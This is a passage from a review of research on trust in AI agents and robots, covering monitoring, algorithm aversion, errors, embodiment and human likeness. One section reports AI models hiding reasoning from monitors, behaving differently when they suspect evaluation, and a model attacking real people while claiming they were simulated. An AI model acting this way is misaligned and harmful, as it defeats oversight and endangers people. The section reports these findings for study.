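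The success of the trusting strategy also depended on the stakes and the length of the relationship. In games of about 20 rounds, it did well at moderate stakes. When every round was worth a thousand times as much, deceivers dominated, because too few rounds remained to make up for one very profitable betrayal. In longer games, the trusting strategy stayed ahead at higher stakes. Occasional checks therefore suit a weekly grocery order that continues for years but are a poor fit for a single $3,000 wedding order.

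The model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which favors the trusting player too much. But it also assumes that the deceiver knows exactly when the trusting player will stop checking, which Han and colleagues describe as the worst case for the trusting player.

The model also equates trust with a rule for checking less, so it explains something closer to reliance than to a willingness to be vulnerable. This view of trust resembles Nguyen's idea that to trust something is to stop questioning it, although the players in the model never stop checking completely. The study had no human participants, and Han and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for experiments to test.

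### Control that lowers trust and control that raises it

Management research gives reasons to expect that control could either strengthen or weaken trust. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) describe organisations in which control and trust work well together because people understand the standards they have to meet and expect to benefit from meeting them. They add that some forms of control may undermine trust.

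In a classic experiment on how control can harm trust, *Surveillance and Trust* (1958), the psychologist Lloyd Strickland had supervisors watch one of two workers much more closely than the other. The two workers performed equally well, but the supervisors came to trust the closely watched worker less and, once they could choose, went on checking him more. Later writers have cited the study for opposite claims. Mayer and colleagues cite it to show that low trust leads to more surveillance, whereas the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer, in *To Build Trust, Cut Down on Surveillance*, cites it to show that monitoring makes employers less trusting. The experiment supports both claims. Because Strickland decided who would be watched at the start, the closer monitoring must have lowered trust first, and the lower trust then led to more monitoring.

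This is probably because people attribute good behaviour to the supervision, much as they attributed the middle manager's inconsistent decision to orders from above. Mayer and colleagues warn that strong controls in an organisation could inhibit trust in this way. A user who has approved a hundred sensible purchases by an agent has learned that it behaves well when it needs her approval, but less about what it would do alone.

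Among people, surveillance can also damage the relationship through its effect on the person being watched. Mayer and colleagues cite the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who suggested that a closely watched employee may take the surveillance as a sign of distrust and double-cross the supervisor in return. The supervisor expects this and keeps watching. This requires a trustee who takes offence, so it applies less obviously to software than Strickland's effect, which requires only a supervisor.

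Experiments that gave users some control over a machine have had more encouraging results. Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle (2017), in *Human-Robot Trust: Just a Button Press Away*, found that people who pressed a button to start a robot reported more trust in it than people who did not. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Many more chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to adjust them also made people more likely to believe that the algorithm's forecasts were better than their own.

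Under the 1995 model, control could have produced these results by raising trust or by lowering perceived risk. People who can correct an algorithm have less to lose from its mistakes, so they may use it more without trusting it more. But small adjustments give little protection against large errors, and a start button hardly protects anyone from a robot that malfunctions, so lower perceived risk is probably not the whole explanation. Perhaps taking part makes people feel that the result is partly theirs. If so, a developer could raise trust by adding controls that don't make its product safer.

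In a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 military aviators a simulation with four simultaneous tasks, including tracking a target and handling communications. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators could switch on automation for any task themselves or wait for a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped.

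Automation stayed on longer when the aviators had started it unprompted (regression coefficient 0.309) than when they had followed a prompt (0.193). Ranes and colleagues conclude that the operator's sense of agency is critical to how people use automation.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The aviators chose when to start the automation, so those who started it without a prompt may have wanted it more. Prompts came only after performance had slipped, when less of the trial was left. The reported standard errors also imply that the difference between the two coefficients is only about 1.75 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2.

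The longer use did not appear to reflect greater trust. In questionnaires, neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how they switched the automation on or how long they used it. The type of job mattered more. They started automation unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources, but in only 24 of 68 for monitoring systems. With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, but the association it found was between control and reliance.

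The more the aviators used the automation, the better they scored, but they did not find the work less demanding. Ranes and colleagues suggest that this was because the aviators were still monitoring the automation.

### Watched and unwatched behaviour

A user who checks an AI agent for a month and then stops is assuming that it will keep behaving the same way. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* describes experiments that tested a similar assumption between people, using repeated trust games. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount grows, and the receiver decides how much to return. Receivers behaved well when they knew in advance that the sender would monitor them, but exploited the sender when they knew she would not. Senders did not expect receivers to be so calculating. They took good behaviour under observation as a sign of good character, and so misplaced their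 trust when they could no longer monitor.

Strickland's supervisors made the opposite mistake by giving a watched worker too little credit. A 15-round trust game with 210 participants, summarised by Decision Science News, suggests that people partly allow for the effect of observation. Participants trusted their partner less after good behaviour in a round with announced monitoring than after the same behaviour when the monitoring was a surprise. Announced monitoring increased trusting behaviour in the monitored rounds but reduced it overall. People seem to know that a watched partner has a reason to behave well, but they misjudge how much difference being watched makes.

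An AI agent's record under supervision can mislead its user even if the agent doesn't try to deceive her. For example, a user who approves each email the agent drafts also corrects some of them and answers the agent's questions, so part of the good record is her own work. There is also growing evidence that AI models respond to signs that someone is testing or watching them.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In one of these tests, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 spent part of 96% of episodes considering whether it was being evaluated. The same article reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

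A model can consider that it might be in a test and carry on regardless, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of episodes. A better measure would be evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. The term comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to this measure by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the audit found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

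*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. In one experiment it cites, the rate of covert actions changed when researchers added or removed reasoning about being tested, which suggests that the awareness itself affects behavior. If so, a good test result overstates how well the model will behave in use.

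The effect can also run the other way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack uninvolved real people during a security test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The belief that it was in a test may have made its behaviour worse, or may have been only an excuse.

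*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that a simulated task is informative only if a model's behaviour in it indicates how it would behave in similar real situations, and that this link may fail if the model recognises the test and acts on that knowledge. More realistic tests may not solve the problem, because many of the risks that worry testers arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI, so the task alone could make a model suspect a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, where people behave differently because they know they are being studied.

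These findings make a month of approved orders weaker evidence of how a shopping agent will behave without approval, because an approval step is a sign that someone will look. However, they come mostly from safety tests and do not show that the agent buys worse groceries without supervision. Random checks after the fact are a better guide, since the agent cannot tell which orders the user will examine. These checks suit groceries, which the user can return, better than email, which someone else has already read by the time the user finds the mistake.

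## Reliability, errors and the user's disposition to trust

A user who checks her AI agent's orders will eventually find a mistake. The 1995 model predicts that her trust will fall but not by how much, and observed reactions vary widely. Some people stop using a good system after a few errors, while others follow a robot they have just watched fail.

### Where trust starts

Glikson and Woolley (2020) reviewed about 150 empirical studies from 1999 to 2019 and sorted AI by its tangibility, the degree to which people can see or touch it. Robots have a body. Virtual agents have a face, a voice or at least a name, but no physical presence. Embedded AI is hidden inside another product, such as a search engine, and users may not know it is there.

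Trust in robots tended to start low and rise as people worked with them, much as it would with a new colleague, while trust in virtual agents and embedded AI tended to start high and fall with experience. This is probably because people expect software to be accurate and are disappointed when it makes mistakes, whereas they expect less of a clumsy-looking robot and are pleasantly surprised when it hands them the right tool. But this pattern comes from comparing different studies with different tasks, and trust will usually fall in an experiment that introduces errors on purpose, whatever form the AI takes.

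The review also predates chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An agent such as a Dot has a name and a face, like a virtual agent, but also works out of sight in its user's mailbox.

Other researchers have used meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into average effects, to estimate how much each cause of trust matters. Peter Hancock and his colleagues did this for robots in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011). The average correlation between trust and the factors they examined was 0.26, and the average effect in experiments was d = 0.71. The robot's own characteristics, especially its performance, mattered most. The environment mattered moderately, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered. However, they had only about twenty usable studies.

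In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023) grouped the possible causes of trust by whether they concern the human trustor, the AI trustee or their shared context. All three groups predicted trust, as did many individual factors, including the AI's reliability and how human-like it seemed. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) note in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* that the effects of user characteristics in this meta-analysis were small, and that the known factors predicted trust least well for chatbots.

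Some of the factors that Kaplan and colleagues identified are unrelated to how well the AI performs. The researchers suggest that designers can use the findings to elicit more or less trust, as required. If so, the developer of a shopping agent could make users more willing to give it their bank cards without improving its performance.

These averages combine studies that measure trust in different ways. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles and found notable inconsistencies in how researchers define and measure trust. If one study records whether people think a chatbot is competent and another records whether they follow its advice, the average describes neither exactly. Researchers have also studied the system's capability more than any other possible cause of trust in AI, with human likeness second, so there is less evidence about the rest. *The Architecture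 of AI-Trust*, a review of 57 studies, puts dynamic factors in a separate category from user and context factors. Errors are presumably dynamic factors, because their effect depends on what the user has already seen.

### What a visible error does

The best-known experiments on this are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business school applicants would do. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another group watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned $1.

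The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare it to a driver who forgives himself for choosing a slow route but stops using a GPS that chose one.

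Participants who saw only the model's forecasts may have been reasonable to trust it less. If they had expected it to be nearly perfect, 15 imperfect forecasts would have disappointed them, and they had no record of their own for comparison. This reasoning does not apply to participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own, because they had seen the model do better. The result is also unlikely to be due to chance in one small sample, because one of the later studies had 1,036 participants.

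The choice risked up to $10, so it required some willingness to be vulnerable. Participants also had to accept either all of the model's forecasts or none. This may have made them warier, since the same researchers later found that people chose an imperfect algorithm more often when they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

*Algorithm Aversion* is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Logg and her co-authors (2019) point out that researchers often cite it as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. In their own experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The two findings are compatible if people readily rely on an algorithm but quickly stop using it after seeing it err.

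Some loss of trust after an error is simply learning, but an early error can do lasting damage even when the user weighs the evidence perfectly. Suppose a user begins as if she had already seen her agent get nine orders right and one wrong, so she expects it to be right 90% of the time. If its first order is wrong, her estimate drops to 9 out of 11, or 82%. If it instead gets 39 orders right and the fortieth wrong, her estimate drops only from 98% to 96%. She would also end at 96% if the error came first and the 39 correct orders followed, because the record is the same. But if she will not use an agent that she thinks is less than 85% reliable, she gives up after the first error and never sees the 39 correct orders.

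The order in which people see a program's errors and correct results also seems to influence their trust, even when they see the whole record. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems* (2020), Mahsan Nourani, Joanie King and Eric Ragan had participants review the work of a program that classifies images. Its accuracy was the same for everyone, but some participants saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. Among participants who knew the subject well, those who saw errors early trusted the program less for the rest of the session, while those who first saw correct results kept adjusting their trust to its performance. Participants who knew little about the subject relied on the program too much because they could not tell when it was wrong.

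A survey at the end of a session may not detect a loss of trust caused by an early failure. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Munjal Desai and his colleagues collected trust ratings while people worked with a robot. Trust fell when the robot became unreliable early in the run, but questionnaires completed afterward did not show the drop.

The kind of error also affects trust. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson found that automated aids lost more trust when they failed at something people find easy. People probably reason that a machine that can't do easy things can't do hard ones. This reasoning works fairly well for judging other people, but what is easy for a person may be hard for a machine, and vice versa. A user whose agent orders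 two cartons of milk instead of one has good reason to doubt its shopping, but less reason to doubt that it can compare insurance policies.

### Errors that users never discover

In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants who watched the model make forecasts learned the actual outcome after each one. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a contract is safe to sign may not find out for years whether the answer was right, and a wrong answer cannot lower her trust until she finds out.

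Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Students in a preliminary study got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an LLM assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. On the first four, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth question measured how much that record had influenced the participant.

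When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, though Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Even 21% is higher than it should be, because there were only two possible answers and participants could have been right every time by choosing the one the wrong assistant argued against.

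Participants relied heavily on the assistants from the start. Their trust in helpful assistants did not gradually grow, and they relied on assistants less only when they had evidence of errors. Glikson and Woolley described the same pattern for virtual agents. A helpful record increased the influence of a bare hint, which gave an answer without any argument, about as much as that of a conversation, which suggests that participants were mainly learning how often the source was right.

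The fourth experiment compared LLM assistants with human advisers. Participants trusted the LLMs more (83% against 65%), and a good record raised trust in the LLMs more than in the humans. These results make it unlikely that people always trust a machine less because of its record, but they don't contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, because the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions.

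The 123 students in the first of these experiments risked very little by getting a physics puzzle wrong, so the experiments measure reliance more directly than willingness to be vulnerable. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was also the one that each participant had been least sure about, which made it easier for the assistant to influence their answer. The third experiment used a question that participants felt confident about, and again the assistant's good record helped only when they received feedback.

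Users get more feedback from an agent that acts for them than from a chatbot that only gives advice, because they can see some of the agent's mistakes, such as a delivery of the wrong groceries. But they are unlikely to notice many others, such as buying coffee that another shop sold for less or filing an important email under advertisements, so their trust can stay high while their losses add up.

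Some people keep trusting an LLM even when they know it has misled them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed people about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Of the participants, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a great deal. A few in the last group had not known about hallucinations and probably lost their trust during the survey, when they saw an example. One participant had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Many participants said their trust depended on how much the answer mattered. In the terms of the 1995 model, these people may trust the chatbot equally in every case and be responding to differences in risk.

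Users also distinguish between kinds of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examined how people responded to chatbots that apologised for their mistakes. After a hallucination, about 18% expressed distrust and 20% made their trust depend on the AI's future performance, compared with 9% and 12% after an ordinary factual error. When the answer was biased, 40% called the error minor and 19% called it severe.

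About one person in ten blamed the factual error or the biased answer on the user. Someone who thinks she asked the wrong question has no reason to trust the chatbot less. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same reaction among Shanghai students. Of the 15 they interviewed, 14 had received bad answers, including invented references for an essay. Many blamed their own wording and rephrased the question, and most rarely considered giving up the chatbot. After a series of bad answers, they were more likely to stop asking that kind of question than to distrust the chatbot in general. This is sensible if the chatbot's ability varies by domain, but a student who blames her own wording for every false answer won't learn from those answers that the chatbot is unreliable.

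### People who followed faulty robots

People sometimes do what a robot asks even after seeing it make mistakes. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Maha Salem and her colleagues (2015) invited 40 people to a house where they met a domestic robot. For half of them it worked properly, and for the other half it made obvious mistakes. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away someone's unopened letters and pour orange juice into a plant pot. Participants who had seen the mistakes rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but the two groups did not differ substantially in how often they did what it asked. The request itself mattered more, because people were less willing to do something they could not undo.

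In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and his colleagues had a robot guide 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it navigated badly. Then smoke filled the corridor, an alarm went off, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they had used.

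Small samples weaken these two studies to different degrees. The main result of the evacuation study is fairly secure, because if all 26 people in a sample do something, it is very likely that at least 89% of similar people would do it in the same situation. Salem and her colleagues found no difference between two groups of about 20, which is much weaker evidence. If the robot's mistakes had reduced compliance from 90% to 70%, an experiment of that size would have missed the effect more often than not.

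A more serious problem is that participants had little to lose by obeying the robot, because the letters and the plant belonged to someone else. They may also have assumed that the researchers had programmed the requests and would not let them do any real harm. In that case they were trusting the researchers, or simply cooperating. The smoke in the evacuation study made the danger look real, but people in a university building during an experiment may still have suspected that the smoke was part of the test. An emergency also leaves people little time to compare a robot's directions with its record.

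These studies show that an error can lower people's opinion of a robot without making them stop following it, but they don't show that people remain willing to be vulnerable to it. Testing that would require a task in which participants could lose something of their own and felt free to refuse, such as letting the robot carry their laptop downstairs.

### Tasks people will and will not hand over

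People's willingness to depend on AI varies with the kind of task, even before they have seen the AI make an error. Min Kyung Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, described management decisions to participants and varied whether a person or an algorithm had made them. For mechanical tasks such as scheduling, participants thought the two equally fair and trustworthy. For tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring, they thought the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective, but trusted them more when the researchers presented the task as more objective.

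The pattern has persisted even though chatbots can now discuss personal problems fluently. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations and asked whom they would turn to for guidance. Overall, the students chose an adult in 35% of cases, an AI such as ChatGPT in 28% and a peer in 25%. The AI's share was 74% in a group of nine mostly factual situations, but adults and peers were the main choice in social and moral ones. The Shanghai students that Qiu and colleagues interviewed used chatbots mostly for schoolwork, and some said they would not take a real emotional difficulty to one.

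A user is therefore likely to be more willing to let the AI agent reorder coffee than answer a hurt message from her sister, even before it has made a mistake at either task. If she refuses to delegate the reply, she may doubt that the agent can do it. She may also think that her sister deserves an answer from her personally, in which case a more capable agent would not change her mind.

### What the user brings

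Meta-analyses have found only small effects of user characteristics on trust in AI. However, individual differences can affect how people perceive the same system. In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen (2008) had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated detector. The students' perceptions of the detector varied with individual differences even when its actual characteristics were the same, and those perceptions explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the actual characteristics explained. The same six questions measured a general disposition to trust before use and trust based on the detector's record afterwards. This fits the role of propensity in the 1995 model.

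Propensity can also affect how much a single error matters. The user who began as if she had seen ten orders lowered her estimate from 90% to 82% when the agent got the first order wrong. A user who also began at 90% but was much surer of it, as if she had seen a hundred orders, would lower hers only to 89%, so she would carry on where the first user gave up.

Self-confidence matters because a user can often do the task herself. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it by hand or leave it to the automation. The operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control. The 1995 model compares trust with perceived risk and does not include self-confidence as a separate factor. A user who hates haggling might let an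 agent sell her old keyboard even if she thinks it is a mediocre negotiator. An experienced seller might think better of the agent and still sell the keyboard herself. Logg and her co-authors likewise found that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's.

Expertise usually brings self-confidence, which can make experts too reluctant to take advice. In the same research, professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. But expertise also helps people notice errors, as it did for the participants who knew enough to catch the image classifier's mistakes. An accountant may therefore be better than her client at spotting an agent's errors in a tax return, but too reluctant to rely on the agent when it is right.

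Some people may resist bad advice because they like to think things through. Jones and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure participants' need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, and found that those with high scores were best able to resist persuasion. Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that people trust AI because they distrust other people, which they call "deferred trust". In the three situations they analysed most closely, students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the AI. However, their three statistical models predicted who would choose it only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a common measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers emphasise a different measure, average precision, on which the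 models scored 0.86 to 0.88. But that measure is almost automatically high when most people make the same choice, and most students chose the AI in these situations.

The design also makes the result hard to interpret. Students had to pick one of five advisers, so a student who ruled out the humans was left with an AI or a voice assistant. She could prefer ChatGPT to a priest without trusting ChatGPT any more than her classmates did. The problem was also imaginary, so her choice exposed her to no risk.

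The evidence on teenagers is similarly modest. Qiu and colleagues surveyed 152 students at three Shanghai schools, expecting trust in chatbots to rise with psychological resilience (the ability to recover from adversity), knowledge of AI and a settled sense of identity, and to fall with social anxiety. Only resilience had a statistically significant correlation with trust (r = 0.183), and it accounted for about 3% of the variation. Because the researchers tested four predictions, this result could easily be due to chance, and it would not remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

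Boys and girls differed more, with boys averaging 39.1 and girls 34.5 on a trust scale from 12 to 60, a gap of about 0.64 standard deviations. Qiu and colleagues had not predicted this gap, and their survey does not explain it. They may have found no clear link between trust and knowledge of AI because the students rated their own knowledge. In the interviews, most students thought they understood AI fairly well, but when the researchers asked how it worked, they could only describe what it does, such as chatting and answering questions.

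## Physical presence and human likeness

OpenAI's Dots appear as fuzzy characters on a screen, and a manufacturer could put similar software into a small robot on the kitchen counter. Either design might make a user more willing to give the agent her bank card, though it would not make the agent more reliable.

Researchers often vary several features at once, so it helps to separate tangibility from anthropomorphism and immediacy behaviours. Anthropomorphism means human-like traits, such as a face or a first name, and also people's tendency to see such traits in a machine. Immediacy behaviours are actions that make an exchange feel close and attentive, such as turning towards the speaker, responding promptly or remembering what the speaker likes. A robot arm in a car factory is tangible but not very human-like, a chatbot called David has a human-like trait but no body, and a nameless program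 that remembers its user's shoe size shows some immediacy without a body or a human-like trait.

Researchers commonly link tangibility and immediacy to cognitive trust, because a body and a quick, relevant response seem to show what a system can do. They link anthropomorphism mainly to emotional trust, because people respond to a face or a friendly voice with the feelings they would have towards a person.

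### What a body adds

Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, reviewed 65 studies to find out when a social robot's body is worth having, since most social robots do no physical work and a character on a screen could do the same job for less money. They note that a robot can communicate through distance, gaze and gestures, and cite earlier work in which agents with such signals seemed more trustworthy, helpful and engaging.

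A body can also show what a machine is capable of. Someone who sees a robot with wheels can guess that it won't climb the stairs, but a user can't tell from an AI agent's appearance whether it can cancel a flight. In the 1995 model, such clues would be information about ability, but they can be wrong. Deng and colleagues list Pepper, a humanoid robot with arms and hands, among the robots built for social interaction that cannot perform traditional functions. A person who judged Pepper by its hands might expect it to lift a heavy pan. Deng and colleagues warn that a misleading body can lead people to use a robot in ways that injure them.

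### The same robot in the room and on a screen

To isolate the effect of physical presence, researchers compare a robot with an image of the same robot. Bainbridge, Hart, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to comply with an unusual request, to put books in the bin, when it was in the room. The difference remained when information added to the video made the robot's gestures clearer, so people were probably not just confused about where it was pointing.

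The request was meant to test trust, but participants had little to lose by throwing away someone else's books. They also kept a greater distance from the robot when it was in the room. They may have done so out of respect or unease, and an uneasy person might do what a robot asks without trusting it. In questionnaires, they rated the interaction more positively when the robot was there, which suggests respect.

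A body seems to help less when the task itself is on a screen. Shinozawa and Yamato (2007), in *Effect of Robot and Screen Agent Recommendations on Human Decision-Making*, describe an experiment that they and two colleagues first published in 2005. They asked 178 people, in six groups of 27 to 31, to name 30 colours by choosing between two unfamiliar names for each, such as vermilion and carmine. Some groups had no adviser. Others had either a rabbit-like robot 30 centimetres tall or an on-screen character with the same voice and a similar appearance and gestures. The adviser gave an opinion on each colour, then nodded if the participant agreed and shook its head if not.

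Half of the groups saw the colours on printed plates and answered on a box with buttons. In these groups, people agreed with the robot more often than with the on-screen character (p = 0.042), and more often than people without an adviser happened to choose the same names (p = 0.003). The other groups saw the colours and answered on a computer display, and there only the on-screen character had a significant effect compared with no adviser (p = 0.043). Shinozawa and Yamato conclude that an adviser is more persuasive when it occupies the same kind of space as the things it talks about.

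The evidence for the robot's advantage with physical objects is stronger than that for the character's advantage on the display. On the display, the character did better than no adviser and the robot did not, but the difference between the robot and the character was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that a body does not always help, but not that it does harm on a screen. An AI agent's user sees most purchases on a display, so a robot might have no more influence over them than an on-screen character.

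The experiment also measured influence rather than trust, because participants did not make themselves vulnerable to the robot by accepting its name for a shade of red. The researchers chose the task to resemble advertising and told participants that there were no correct answers.

People may also like a robot without confiding in it. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007), a robot or a computer agent interviewed people about their health. People had the most positive attitude towards the robot in the room, but they told it the least about themselves. Admitting to bad habits exposes a person to judgement, so disclosure is closer to risk taking in relationship than a favourable rating is. Perhaps people concealed things from the robot, as they do from a doctor, because it felt like somebody was there. If so, the robot's physical presence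 made people less willing to be vulnerable to it by making it seem more like a social being.

Participants also remembered less of their conversation with the robot in the room. Kennedy and colleagues report the suggested explanation that the novelty of a physical robot distracts people. A body can therefore draw attention to the robot and away from its advice.

It is unclear whether people respond to a robot because it is nearby or because it is real. Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, found that people reacted similarly to a real robot even when it was in another room, which suggests that being real matters more. Jamy Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and favoured presence as the explanation. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on video or animated characters, and people saw them more positively.

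More recent evidence makes the advantage of physical presence look less certain. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different*, combined studies that compared robots in the room with versions on screens or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human-like the robots seemed to people, how strongly people felt they were in social company, or how engaged people were. They conclude that virtual robots are a viable alternative to physical ones in research.

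However, a non-significant result does not show equivalence. For engagement, the average correlation was −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.04, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a fairly large one. Results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, and trust was not among the outcomes. Esterwood and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots did better on objective measures, such as observed behaviour, but not on what people said about them.

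If presence mainly affects behaviour, studies that measure only compliance may overstate the role of trust. In *Do humans trust robots too much?*, a news report that ISPR reposted, the researcher Booth describes people who let a robot into a student dormitory. Only one person considered whether the robot was authorised to enter. Booth worries that people trust robots too much, and letting in an unknown machine could be dangerous. But one participant admitted that she had let it in to get a Snapchat video, so she acted at least partly out of curiosity, as Matt Robb did when he let Muse sell his keyboard.

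### Faces, gaze and touch

Human-like features can raise trust in a robot, but the size of the effect varies. In two meta-analyses of earlier experiments, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that social cues had small effects overall, but that changes to a robot's face or movements could have medium to large effects on trust and on the feeling of social company. Eileen Roesler, who led another meta-analysis of human-like robots, told the German science news service idw that many people believe some human likeness improves how we see and deal with robots, but that the effects do not appear everywhere.

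Artificial figures that look too human can also provoke a negative emotional reaction, known as the "uncanny valley". Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman write in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* that this reaction hinders comfortable, trust-based interaction with lifelike robots and virtual characters, though researchers do not agree on its cause. Developers therefore cannot assume that each added human feature will increase trust.

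It is hard to separate the effect of a human-like body from the effect of what the robot does with it. *A pat on the hand from a humanoid robot boosts positive feelings* (PsyPost, 2021) describes an experiment by Laura Hoffmann and Nicole Krämer in which 48 students talked to a robot counsellor about two feet tall, which an experimenter controlled from another room. The students whom the robot patted on the hand felt more positive and complied more with it than the others did. Patting is an immediacy behaviour, but it requires a body, and it may only be pleasant from a machine with something like a hand. The experiment doesn't show whether a pat from a different robot would have the same effect.

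Shinozawa and Yamato came closer to separating them by changing only where their robot looked. In the original experiment, the rabbit robot turned its head to follow the participant's. When they switched this off, its advice no longer had a significant effect compared with no adviser. A second robot, with only a head and neck, produced the same pattern in two groups of 14. Part of the apparent effect of having a body may therefore come from seeming to pay attention. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between robots with and without tracking was not reported as significant, and the rabbit without tracking still had somewhat more influence than the on-screen character.

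People may respond to human-like cues because they infer the machine's intentions and skill from them. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 2,187 adults in China about 19 possible influences on trust, including human likeness. The strongest were perceived warmth (good intentions) and perceived competence, which correspond roughly to benevolence and ability in the 1995 model. These two also partly accounted for the effects of the other influences. On this evidence, a friendly face should raise trust most when it leads people to think that the system means well or is good at its job.

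The survey recorded opinions about AI in general at a single time, so it cannot show that perceived warmth causes trust. Its trust scale also combined willingness to be vulnerable ("I am willing to allow AI to make all decisions") with belief about trustworthiness ("I think AI is more trustworthy than humans"), which Mayer and colleagues wanted to keep separate. Perceived warmth would almost certainly predict answers to the second item.

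### Chatbots and agents without a body

Most people now use AI as text or a voice on a device they already own. A named agent in a window is more tangible than AI hidden inside a shop's website, but it has no body, so its social cues have to come from its name, picture, voice, persona and writing style.

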